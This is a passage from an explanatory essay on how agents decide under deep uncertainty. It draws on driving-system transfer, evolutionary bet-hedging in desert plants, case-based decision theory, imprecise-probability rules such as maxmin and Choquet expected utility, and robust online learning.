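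This standard requires no assumptions about how the river behaves, but Bowling and Elelimy admit that it can't rank two agents, because each agent meets different situations. It also shares a weakness with asymptotic optimality, since no modification would help a robot that is already at the bottom of the river. Bowling and Elelimy change how a learner is judged but still define the agent's goal as maximising expected discounted reward, on the assumption that its preferences satisfy the axioms of the reward hypothesis.

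### A world bigger than the agent

The calendar example depended on a robot with too little memory. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think most agents are permanently in this position. Their *big world hypothesis*, published in 2024, is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy, however long it trains. Javed presented an early version in a talk (Amii, 2023). A world that is too big seems to keep changing, even when its laws are fixed, because the agent keeps running into parts that its model left out. The agent does best to keep a rough model of its present surroundings and revise it as they change, which researchers call *tracking*.

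The hypothesis also poses a problem for Bayesian agents. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that an agent larger than its environment could represent every way the environment might be, but an agent that is part of its environment can't. Its model is therefore likely to be misspecified, and the guarantees that the prior's influence fades as evidence accumulates don't apply. A small agent can still learn something. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh cite a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that limits how far a certain bounded learner can fall behind the best unbounded one. The limit depends on the size of the agent and the complexity of the environment, so it needn't be small in a very big world.

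Researchers have found the idea hard to test. A small agent has to choose what to take in, keep and discard. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing test environments don't reproduce this problem well and change in unnatural ways. Limiting the agent's memory would be a simple alternative, but then the test wouldn't show whether larger agents do better.

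Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, avoid this by making the agent part of the environment. They model the world as an endless grid of cells that update by a local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life, and the agent as a finite patch of that grid. The agent's goal is *interactivity*, which means behaving in increasingly complex ways that it can still learn to predict. In experiments, they measured this by how much better an agent's predictions were than those of a copy that had stopped learning. Ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew.

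In this setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. But that result depends a good deal on the goal, which directly rewards continued learning. A robot that only has to deliver parcels might do well for years in an equally big world by following a fixed rule such as "take the hill road if the alarm sounds". The size of the world matters to an agent only to the extent that the parts it has left out affect how well it achieves its goal.

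Adapting to change also means discarding old knowledge. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) judges a learner by its errors on its current task, not by how much it has forgotten of earlier ones. In the simple models it analyses, the balance between adapting and retaining depends on how long each task lasts. After a dry year, a robot that discards everything it knew about floods will adapt quickly to dry weather but will have to learn about floods again.

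### Driving in a new country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues wrote that it seemed "exceedingly ambitious" to train a self-driving system only in the US and then use it in the UK without retraining, although human drivers manage the change with some discomfort.

Wayve, a London company that trains one neural network to drive in many places, began expanding from the UK to the US in October 2024, according to UKTN (2025). EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the company first tested its British system in the US without any local training, then added 500 hours of American driving collected over eight weeks. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the system learned local habits such as turning right on a red light and came close to its British level. Since 500 hours is very little data for learning to drive from nothing, the system clearly carried over much of what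 it had learned in Britain. But it still needed those hours to come close to its British level, whereas British tourists drive in the US without eight weeks of training.

Wayve's driving system needed less local training in later transfers to new countries. EV Magazine reports that, without tuning, it performed three times as well in Germany as it initially had in the US. In Japan, EVMagz reports, performance doubled within a month when local recordings made up only 1% of the data. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a tour of 90 cities on three continents with a single model and no retraining. By 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to an announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

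That is far more than one would have expected from the January 2025 warning. But according to the same announcement, the model had trained on data from over 70 countries, and "zero-shot" here means without tuning for the particular city. According to a Wayve slide presentation, the company had either no data or only a little from partners for 61% of the cities on its tour. A new city in a familiar country tests the system on unfamiliar streets much more than on unfamiliar rules.

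Commercial services are a poorer test, because companies prepare for each place and regulators decide when they may start. Uber and Wayve launched a service in London, Wayve's home city, in September with a human ready to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Waymo, which already carries passengers without drivers in many American cities, planned to start in London the same month but still had no permit on 15 September, according to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026). The missing permit doesn't show that its cars couldn't cope. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to map the streets there and test with specialist drivers before its launch.

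None of these cases tests the exact transfer that Lehman and colleagues had in mind, in which a system trained only on American data drives on British roads with no further training. The closest is Wayve's first test in the US, where the system needed local data to approach its usual standard. Companies can now largely avoid the problem by training on data from so many countries that few places are wholly new. Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "anticipate-and-train". They accept that it works for a wide range of ordinary situations, but expect it to fail in situations unlike any in the data the designers collected.

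### Unfamiliar work

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on a much wider range of tasks. It gives them real paid freelance projects and records how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

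A sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents trained in a closed world will stay helpless outside it. No designer wrote down the states of these projects in advance, and an agent has to work out what each client wants. But people already buy and sell these kinds of freelance work, so the agent may have seen many similar projects in training. Each project also comes with a brief, and a failed attempt does no lasting damage. The index is therefore little evidence of how an agent would respond to an unfamiliar and dangerous hazard, such as the first deadly mushroom it meets.

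The rise may have come from agents getting better at handling new problems, or from developers training them on so much more that fewer problems are new to them. These explanations have different consequences for the dispute, but a single success rate isn't enough to tell them apart. It is also too easy to assume, once the results are known, that the tasks an agent completed resembled its training data and the ones it failed didn't. A fair test would require ranking the projects beforehand by how closely they resembled the agent's training, then measuring how steeply its success fell as the resemblance weakened.

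## Do organisms cope with novelty only because the future resembles the past?

Animals and plants also meet unfamiliar conditions, and nobody trains them beforehand. Lehman and colleagues build much of their case against reinforcement learning on this comparison. Natural selection assigns no probabilities and has no utility function or list of states, yet it has produced organisms that thrive in places their ancestors never saw. If this is right, an agent can be robust to Knightian uncertainty without expected-utility reasoning, and engineers should find out what evolution has that their methods lack.

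### How evolution deals with the unforeseen

Lehman and colleagues think organisms cope with novelty because of four features of evolution that reinforce one another. Organisms keep diversifying, so many different ways of living exist at any time. Each is in effect a bet that the future will suit, say, large reptiles or small mammals. Lineages whose bets fail die out, and no lineage becomes safe, however long it has survived. Organisms also form part of one another's surroundings, so a new adaptation in one species puts others in a situation new to them. Finally, evolution's search is open-ended, because mutation can alter any part of an organism, including the way it learns.

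The results can look like foresight. Some pines keep their cones shut until a fire has cleared the ground of competitors. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones. This rule is crude enough to work on animals no toad has met before. Mammals scare easily, which saves their lives when the danger is real and does little harm otherwise.

Lehman and colleagues discuss the zebra mussel, which outcompeted native species in the Great Lakes and clogged water intake pipes. They also discuss the trilobite, which flourished for over 200 million years until better-adapted animals, such as early jawed fish, drove it into decline. They take the trilobite's decline to show that a bet on the future can fail after any length of time.

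The trilobite also shows that evolution can be robust even when the species it produces are not. Lehman and colleagues think that life on Earth would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war, though many species would not. A company with a thousand delivery robots could imitate this process by giving them different programs and copying the programs of those that survived the next surprise. A single robot can't do that, because if its program fails there is nothing left to copy. The biological argument is therefore more useful for designing a population of agents than for a single agent choosing which road to take.

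### An inherited prior

Defenders of the expected-utility model reply that organisms succeed in new conditions only when those conditions share some structure with the old ones. Sense organs, for example, take energy to maintain, and Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge (2018) point out in *Biochemical Szilard engines for memory-limited inference* that these organs rely on conditions at one place and time carrying information about conditions nearby. Fleig and Balasubramanian (2023), in *Playing it safe*, go further and describe everything an organism does as a bet that assumes some model of the world, whether or not the organism represents that model. On this view, an organism inherits a prior in the form of its body and instincts.

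The comparison with a prior has a mathematical basis. Suppose half the plants in a valley belong to variant A and half to variant B, and in a wet year A triples while B's numbers stay the same. A's share rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Bayes' rule produces the same change for two equally probable hypotheses when the evidence is three times as probable under one as under the other. The original mix of variants corresponds to the prior, and a variant missing from the mix can't spread, just as a hypothesis with probability zero can't gain support.

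Mutation has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, because it can add a variant that was missing. This is the strongest part of the biological argument, since a Bayesian agent's hardest problem was a possibility it had never conceived of. But mutations alter existing organisms, so some new variants are more likely to arise than others. Lehman and colleagues mention people born with six working fingers on each hand, which is possible because human development can build an extra finger without fingers having to evolve again. The past therefore affects which new variants appear, as well as which ones survive.

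The reply can easily become circular. After the fact, one can say that a species thrived because its new home resembled the old one in the respects that mattered, or died out because it didn't. The reply is useful only if one names those respects before the outcome is known. This is possible for zebra mussels, which need calcium for their shells. They succeeded in another Great Lake but have largely failed to spread through the open waters of Lake Superior, which are cold and poor in calcium. A biologist could have predicted this difference from a water sample.

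### Failed invasions, traps and extinctions

Successful invaders are also a biased sample of introduced species. A species that dies in a ship's ballast tank causes no trouble, so people are unlikely to notice it. According to the "tens rule", an old rule of thumb in ecology, about one introduced species in ten establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. The true rates vary a good deal, and are much higher for some groups of animals. But if the rule held exactly, a thousand introductions would produce ten pests, and someone who studied only those ten would overestimate how well organisms cope with new environments.

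In many successful invasions, the native species fail to cope with novelty. The native mussels of the Great Lakes, for example, had never encountered zebra mussels. The brown tree snake reached Guam in the middle of the twentieth century and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator.

Sometimes an organism fails because it treats a new situation as a familiar one, which biologists call an *evolutionary trap*. Mayflies find water by the way its surface polarises light, and some lay their eggs on roads because dark asphalt polarises light similarly. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea but may now be a lit hotel. These animals fail because they respond to a cue that no longer goes with what they need, not because they lack information about their surroundings. A trained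 system may fail in a similar way outside its training data. This kind of *evolutionary mismatch*, in which a trait suits past conditions better than present ones, is what we would expect if the defender's reply is right.

By common estimates, more than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct. The ancestors of every organism alive today survived every crisis since life began, but this would be true even if they had survived by luck. If a thousand lineages each faced ten crises, with an even chance of surviving each one, about one lineage would survive all ten, and its chance of surviving the next would still be one half.

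But lineages do differ in hardiness, so survival is some evidence of it. Suppose half of all lineages have a 1% chance of dying out in any thousand years and the other half have a 10% chance. After 50,000 years, about 60% of the hardy lineages remain but only 0.5% of the fragile ones, so more than 99% of the survivors are hardy. Lehman and colleagues use this kind of reasoning, known as the *Lindy effect*, to argue that an adaptable solution with a long record is more likely to last than an untested one. This filtering works without stating any probabilities, but its success still depends on future dangers having some resemblance to past ones. A lineage that has survived fifty droughts is probably good at surviving droughts, but its record is much weaker evidence of how it would fare against a new predator.

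### How many seeds should germinate?

Plants that live in deserts offer a precise example of how natural selection prepares organisms for uncertainty. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and a plant's seeds can't tell which is coming. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A seed that stays dormant survives as one seed. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year, the population changes by a factor of

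1 + 3g in a good year, and 1 − g in a bad year.

The average of the two factors is 1 + g, so the expected number of seeds next year is highest if every seed germinates. The expected number then doubles each year, but the first bad year kills every seed. After ten years, the population has one chance in 1,024 of surviving. The high average comes entirely from that case, in which there are about a million seeds for every seed at the start.

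Growth over many years is the product of the yearly growth factors, so the long-run rate is their *geometric mean*, which here is the square root of (1 + 3g)(1 − g). It is highest when a third of the seeds germinate. The population then doubles in good years and shrinks by a third in bad ones, so its long-run growth factor is √(2 × 2/3), or about 1.155, a year.

| Share germinating | Good year | Bad year | One-year average | Long-run yearly growth |
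|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.155 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*Bet-hedging* means giving up some average success for protection against bad years. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) traces the mathematics to work on gambling that John Kelly published in 1956. A gambler who wins an even-money bet 60% of the time has the highest expected wealth if he stakes everything every time, but he will soon be ruined. His wealth grows fastest in the long run if he stakes a fifth of it each time.

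Expected-utility theory can explain why the strategy with the highest average loses. Multiplying the yearly factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so the winning strategy is the one with the highest expected logarithm of growth. We can therefore describe the plant as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of the number of seeds, even though the plant, like a robot with one hard-wired rule about an alarm, calculates nothing.

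The description also reveals a probability hidden in the plant. If p is the chance of a good year, the best fraction to germinate is (4p − 1)/3 whenever p is above one quarter, and zero otherwise. A plant that germinates a third of its seeds is behaving as though p were one half. It has some room for error, because its population still grows as long as fewer than about 63% of years are bad. But if bad years rise to 90%, the yearly growth factor becomes

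2^0.1 × (2/3)^0.9 ≈ 0.74,

and the population shrinks by about a quarter a year. A million seeds would typically dwindle to one in less than fifty years. The best strategy would now be to keep every seed dormant, at least in this simple model, where dormant seeds never die. Hedging protects the plant from bad years at roughly the rate its ancestors met them, which makes it a defence against risk and a poor one against Knightian uncertainty.

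A lineage that adjusts to recent conditions also risks overreacting to them. After five consecutive good years, the observed frequency of good years is 100%, and a plant tuned to that figure would germinate all its seeds and die out in the next bad year. Fleig and Balasubramanian argue that when information is scarce, organisms do better to pull their estimates away from such extremes. Combining those five years with a prior that treats every probability of a good year as equally likely gives an estimate of 6/7 instead of 1, and the plant keeps about a fifth of its seeds dormant. In their model of bacteria that switch at random between forms, this kind of bias makes the colony grow faster. The safest strategy they find for an organism with little information therefore comes from a well-chosen Bayesian prior.

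An organism can also prepare for uncertainty by putting off a decision. The worm *C. elegans* has to choose early in life between committing to reproduction and keeping open the option of becoming a *dauer*, a dormant larva that can wait for months. Keeping the option open takes up to seven hours longer, during which the worm may die. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty* (Avery, 2014) values each path using methods for pricing financial options. If conditions are certain to be good and a reproductive larva is worth one dauer, committing is worth 0.68 dauers and waiting 0.51. If good and bad conditions are equally likely, and a reproductive larva is worth two dauers in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, committing is still worth 0.68 but waiting is worth 0.76. A reproductive larva is worth one dauer on average in both cases, so a worm that responded only to the average would choose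 wrongly in one of them.

Avery calculates expected values to explain why flexibility is valuable. So neither the worm nor the seed is a counterexample to expected-utility theory, provided we choose the right quantity to average.

### Who is the maximiser?

*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha, 2011) compares utility with biological fitness and argues that evolution has more in common with *non-expected* utility theories, which give up the independence axiom, than with expected-utility theory. Non-expected utility theories distinguish two reasons for avoiding a gamble. A person may prefer $5 to a 50% chance of $10 because a second $5 is worth less to her than the first, or because she dislikes risk itself. Expected-utility theory has to represent both reasons with the same curved utility function.

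According to Okasha, the same two reasons apply to animals. Suppose an animal can count on 5 units of food in one place, or get either 9 or 1 with equal probability in another. The safe place may be better because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. But even if offspring increase in proportion to food, selection may favour the animal whose number of offspring varies less.

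A germinating seed has an even chance of leaving four seeds or none, so it leaves two on average, while a dormant seed leaves one. A seed that maximised its own expected offspring would therefore always germinate. If good and bad luck struck each seed separately, depending on where it fell, instead of striking the whole desert at once, about half the seeds in a large population would succeed every year. Germinating them all would then double the population each year. Each seed would face the same gamble as before, but the best strategy would be different, so no utility function over a seed's own offspring can fit both cases.

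We can restore expected utility by treating the lineage as the agent, or by including the fate of the other seeds in the description of each outcome. Both moves are legitimate, but they make the theory fit by choosing the agent or the outcomes to suit it, much as redescribing the outcomes did for the choices in Allais's example. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* finds that evolved behaviour maximises a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility when the environment changes birth and death rates, but not when disasters suddenly cut the population.

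The long-run growth rate isn't always the right thing to maximise either. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) points out that it assumes an infinite future, which no real lineage or gambler has. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 individuals. In one case, a hedging strategy multiplied the population by 0.8 or 0.79 each generation, and a specialist strategy by 0.6 or 1.0, with equal probability. The hedger has the higher geometric mean. Its populations were more likely to be alive during the first 30 generations, but after about 40 generations the specialist's were. Both were shrinking, and a population that varies more has a better chance of an exceptional run of luck. The differences in survival were extremely small, and Okabe and colleagues still consider the geometric mean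 a useful guideline. But their result means that which strategy is most robust depends on the period considered.

### What desert plants do

The ecologist Dan Cohen worked out the theory of germination in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). His model gives the best fraction for any probabilities of good and bad yields, and allows for seeds that die in the soil. According to Rees (1994), Cohen also showed that when a successful plant produces very many seeds, the best fraction is roughly the probability of a good year. (With 100 seeds per plant instead of four, our formula gives 0.495 when good and bad years are equally likely.)

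The model predicts that species whose success varies more from year to year should germinate a smaller share of their seeds. Lawrence Venable tested this on wild plants at Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarises 21 years of his data, in which the species most sensitive to rainfall had the lowest germination fractions. Plants also make some use of *predictive germination*, in which seeds respond to signs that the season will be good. Gremer, Kimball and Venable considered both this and hedging in 12 species in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*. Because the signs are imperfect, plants benefit from combining the two.

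Other plants fit the theory badly. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022), in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, followed 20 populations of a Californian wildflower, *Clarkia xantiana*, for 15 years. Delayed germination improved long-term growth in only seven of them, and the best germination fractions were two to five times higher than the real ones, so the plants seem far too cautious. Perhaps dormancy has some other benefit, or 15 years is too short to include the rare disasters that shaped the species. The second explanation would support the view that evolution prepares organisms for events that no record shows, but it remains a guess without evidence of those disasters.

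A study of climate change comes closer to a test of the similarity reply. Ortiz-Ross (2025) reports in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* that William Cuello and colleagues used 30 years of data on 10 species of Sonoran Desert annuals to model the effects of scarcer and less reliable rain. Every species declined in the model. Less rain did more harm than less reliable rain, probably because these plants are already adapted to variation but still need a certain amount of water. Letting each species switch at once to the best germination strategy for the new climate helped only a little. These results are predictions, not observations, but they are what one would expect if bet-hedging prepares a plant for more of a familiar kind of trouble and does little against a new kind.

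### Deciding by similar cases

If organisms succeed by relying on resemblance, an artificial agent might do so directly, without the detour through states and probabilities. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a rule of this kind. The agent remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem q, the act it chose and the result r. Faced with a new problem p, it gives each act a the score

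U(a) = sum over past cases in which it chose a of s(p, q) · u(r),

where s(p, q) is the similarity of the two problems and u(r) is the utility of the result. It chooses the act with the highest score. Their later book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, recommends the theory for situations in which neither the states nor their probabilities are given or easy to construct.

Suppose our robot sees snow for the first time. It treats a 30-minute trip as acceptable and measures utility as minutes saved relative to that. It remembers three trips.

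| Past trip | Minutes | Utility | Similarity to today | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road, dry | 10 | +20 | 0.3 | +6 |
| River road, flooded | 60 | −30 | 0.6 | −18 |
| Hill road, raining | 25 | +5 | 0.5 | +2.5 |

The river road scores −12 and the hill road 2.5, so the robot takes the hill road. It didn't need to list snow as a possible state. If a warden turns it back tomorrow, it can add the trip to its memory, whereas a Bayesian robot would have to add a new state and take probability from the old ones.

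One odd feature of the theory is that an act can win merely by being familiar, because scores are sums. An act the robot has never tried scores zero, so whether the robot tries something new depends on its standard of 30 minutes, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call an *aspiration level*. If the hill road reliably takes 25 minutes, its score stays positive and the robot never tries the river road, even if that road would average 20. *Case-Based Optimization* acknowledges that such an agent may settle for an act and never experiment, however often it faces the same problem. If the robot's standard were 22 minutes, the hill road would score below zero and the untried river road would score higher.

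A more serious problem is that an agent's memory contains no case in which it died. An agent that has eaten only harmless mushrooms will give a positive score to eating a similar-looking one, even if that one is deadly. It could learn caution from what happened to others, or get it from a designer or an evolutionary history that had already eliminated reckless agents, but it could not learn it from its own experience.

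### Is similarity a prior under another name?

In the snow example, similarity functions much like probability. We can turn the robot's similarities into a probability by taking a weighted frequency. Flooded mornings have 0.6 of the total weight of 0.9 among its river trips, so the probability of a flood is two-thirds. The river road then has an expected time of 43 minutes, and an expected-utility maximiser would also go over the hill. If the robot judged a snowy morning to be more like dry mornings, with similarities of 0.7 for dry and 0.2 for flooded, the river road would score +8 and the case-based robot would take it. The weighted frequency of floods would be 0.22 and the expected time 21 minutes, so the maximiser would take it too.

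Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2010), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, propose defining objective probabilities in this way. The two theories also have similar foundations. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in CBDT*, prove that if an agent's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, one can derive both a similarity function and a utility function from those choices, as Savage derived probabilities and utilities. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy here either, since a robot could consistently treat any two mornings with even-numbered dates as similar.

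Unlike a case-based score, which can include only results that have already happened, a prior can give some probability to a landslide that the robot has imagined but never met. The case-based robot, however, doesn't need a complete list of possibilities. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) combines the two approaches in a model of an agent that gives weight both to general theories and to particular past cases. A prior and a similarity function both supply an inductive bias, which the agent can't get from experience alone.

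Similarity may be easier to improve than a prior, because an agent can test it on its own records. Gilboa and colleagues suggest estimating the similarity function from data. Suppose the mill upstream floods the river every Monday and Thursday. The robot can use its records to predict whether the river flooded on each past morning from what happened on the others, first treating mornings with the same weather as similar, then mornings on the same weekday. The second measure will predict far better, so the robot should use it. This method works for any feature that has varied in the past and that the robot has recorded. The robot can't use it to learn how much something matters if that thing has always stayed the same, such as the dam upstream or the absence of by-laws.

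Knowledge of causes can help an organism judge which similarities to the past are relevant when records of past outcomes can't. Mayflies treat roads like ponds because both polarise light, and for most of their history no record of successful egg-laying would have counted against treating the two as similar. Someone who knows that the eggs need water can predict that laying them on asphalt will fail before any mayfly tries it. That knowledge also comes from past cases, but they are cases about what keeps eggs alive, and many of them don't involve mayflies or roads.

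## Which decision rules work without a reliable prior, and what do they cost?

When people don't know the odds, many choose in a way that fits no single assignment of probabilities. For example, a larger version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. If a winning bet pays $10, many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are one third for red and two thirds for "green or blue". The chance of green could be anything from zero to two thirds, and the chance of "red or blue" anything from one third to one.

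We can represent the beliefs of such a person by a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling the urn, instead of a single distribution. This is called *imprecise probability*. If she judges every bet by its lowest chance of winning, red scores 1/3 and green 0, while "green or blue" scores 2/3 and "red or blue" 1/3, so she makes both of Ellsberg's choices. (The pattern is common in experiments but not universal. Some experiments find that people prefer unknown odds when they stand to lose money.)

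### Three rules for one river

Suppose the delivery robot knows only that the probability p of a flood lies between 0.1 and 0.45. The river road takes 10 + 50p minutes on average, and the hill road always takes 25.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.275 | p = 0.45 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 15 | 23.75 | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| Hill road | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

An expected-utility maximiser has to settle on one value of p. If it uses the midpoint, 0.275, it expects the river road to take 23.75 minutes and goes that way.

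*Maxmin expected utility* chooses the act whose worst expected result over the whole range is best. The river road's worst expected time is 32.5 minutes and the hill road's is 25, so a robot using this rule takes the hill road.

Under *minimax regret*, the robot takes the road whose largest regret is smaller. A road's regret at a given p is how many minutes longer it takes than the better road at that p. The river road's largest regret is 7.5 minutes, when p is 0.45, and the hill road's is 10 minutes, when p is 0.1, so the robot takes the river road. Savage discussed a version of this rule at length in the second half of his book, the part that Binmore reads as a theory for large worlds.

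The maxmin robot uses only the top of the range, so it goes over the hill whenever the highest possible p is above 0.3, even if the lowest is zero. The minimax-regret robot uses both ends. With only these two roads, it always makes the same choice as the midpoint robot, because the river road's largest possible regret is smaller than the hill road's exactly when the midpoint is below 0.3.

Adding a third option can make the two rules choose differently. Suppose a ferry takes 30 minutes on dry mornings and 10 during a flood, when high water lets it use a direct channel. Its average is 28 minutes at p = 0.1 and 21 at p = 0.45. The river road's largest regret is now 32.5 − 21 = 11.5, the ferry's is 13 and the hill road's is still 10. The minimax-regret robot therefore switches from the river road to the hill road, even though it doesn't take the ferry. The midpoint robot still takes the river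 road, because it expects the ferry to take longer, at 24.5 minutes.

Economists usually regard such a switch as a mistake. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that choices aimed at robustness inherently depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This is reasonable if the robot can learn something from the ferry about what it stands to lose. But a rival who wanted the river road to himself could then make the robot avoid it by advertising a ferry.

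### Axioms for a set of priors

Like expected utility, maxmin has a representation theorem. In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and require that an act be at least as good as another if it has better results in every state. They weaken independence, so that a preference between two acts has to survive mixing each with a third only if the third has the same result in every state. They also add an axiom called *uncertainty aversion*, which says that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

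Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might accept that. A person who is indifferent between betting on green and betting on blue can toss a coin to choose. She then wins with probability one third whatever the proportion of green to blue, the same as with a bet on red, so she is no longer uncertain about the odds. Under full independence, she couldn't prefer the coin toss to either bet.

An agent that satisfies these axioms behaves as though it had a utility function and a set of priors, and judged each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. Unless the agent is indifferent among all acts, its preferences determine a unique closed, convex set of priors. As with Savage's theorem, the axioms don't guarantee that the set is accurate.

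*Choquet expected utility*, which David Schmeidler also developed, replaces the set of priors with weights that need not add up to 1. The robot gives "dry" a weight of 0.55 and "flooded" a weight of 0.1, the lowest probability each could have. The missing 0.35 represents its ignorance. To value the river road, the robot starts with the worst case, 60 minutes, and subtracts the 50 minutes a dry road would save, multiplied by the weight of "dry". This gives 60 − 0.55 × 50 = 32.5 minutes. With more possible results, the robot still starts with the worst and multiplies each successive improvement by the weight of doing at least that well. The total is the *Choquet integral*, which equals the ordinary expected value when the weights add up like ordinary probabilities.

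Here it also equals the maxmin value, because the missing weight goes to the worst result. Other weights would make the robot bolder. For example, if it gave "dry" its highest possible probability, 0.9, it would count the river road as taking 15 minutes.

Binmore's extension of Savage's theory to larger worlds uses both extremes. The agent gives an event it can't measure a lower probability, equal to that of the largest measurable event inside it, and an upper probability, equal to that of the smallest measurable event that contains it. It then scores the event by a weighted average of the two, and Binmore argues that an agent using this formula would be irrational to weight them unequally. With equal weights, the robot gives "flooded" a score of 0.275 and behaves like the midpoint robot.

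These scores are still not probabilities. Suppose the 200 balls could be green, blue or yellow. The lower probability of green is then 0 and its upper probability is two thirds, and the same is true of "green or blue". Both bets score one third, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though the second also wins on blue. Maxmin has the same problem, since it scores both bets zero.

### The missing probability in AIXI's beliefs

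Hutter's AIXI can also have missing weight. Its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output and no algorithm can find and remove them all. Earlier work treated the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that treating the shortfall as ignorance of what comes next is equally natural, and they use the Choquet integral to value a policy under that interpretation.

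If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two readings give the same value, because the worst continuation the agent can imagine is a reward of zero for ever, which is no worse than death. In other cases they can disagree. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts at half its value, and each later one has half the weight of the one before. If the end means no more reward, always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action. If the end means only that the agent doesn't know what comes next, and it knows that no reward is ever below 1, its worst case after the end is a reward of 1 for ever. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers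 the risky action.

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tracks a real chance of death, but also that reading it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent that does assume the worst still maximises expected utility if a history that breaks off is assigned the utility of its worst continuation.

### Learning when only part of the world is predictable

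If the maxmin robot can see the river only by taking the river road, it will stay on the hill and never find out whether its caution is justified. To learn, an agent must sometimes try an option that it would reject based on its worst case.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, show how an agent can do this when its models describe only part of its surroundings. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when a household robot pushes them, but not how people behave, and people may react to what the robot did earlier. In their framework, a model therefore gives each action a *set* of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. On each round, the observation may come from any distribution in the set, even one chosen adversarially with full knowledge of the past.

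For the delivery robot, one such model might be "whoever works the sluice, the river road's expected time is never above 22 minutes". This model doesn't predict when any particular flood will happen. If it is true and on the robot's list, the robot can learn to average 22 minutes or less in the long run. If several models on the list are true, the robot can learn to do about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. The robot is pessimistic within each model, but it also chooses actions that help it find out which models are true.

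The agent makes its forecasts by running something like a betting market. Each model is a bettor with some starting wealth, and it bets against any forecast that falls outside what the model allows. The agent sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true model would keep winning if the forecasts kept contradicting it, but it can't win more than the total wealth, so the forecasts must eventually stop contradicting it. Another bettor wins whenever the agent overestimates its rewards, which limits such overestimates. The starting wealth acts as a prior, and its influence is limited in much the same way as the prior's in Solomonoff's mixture.

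In one standard class of problems, the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, whereas the bound for an earlier method grew with T^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, after a million rounds the first is 1,000 and the second is 10,000.

This is the most promising of the formal answers to the prior problem, because a vague statement about the world is more likely to be true than a complete description of it. But at least one model on the list still has to be true, and a very vague one guarantees very little. The model's statement also has to hold on every round, whatever the agent did before. If a bridge collapses and the robot can make no more trips, no useful statement about later trips would hold. Appel and Kosoy's algorithms also take too much computation to be practical, and they leave that problem open.

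### When it pays to calculate less

A robot with poor information can also use a simple rule that needs little information. The best-known evidence comes from investment. In 1952, Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the best balance between return and risk, given each asset's average return, how much it varies, and how the returns move together. An investor has to estimate these quantities from past data. For 25 assets, that means estimating 25 averages and 325 variances and covariances.

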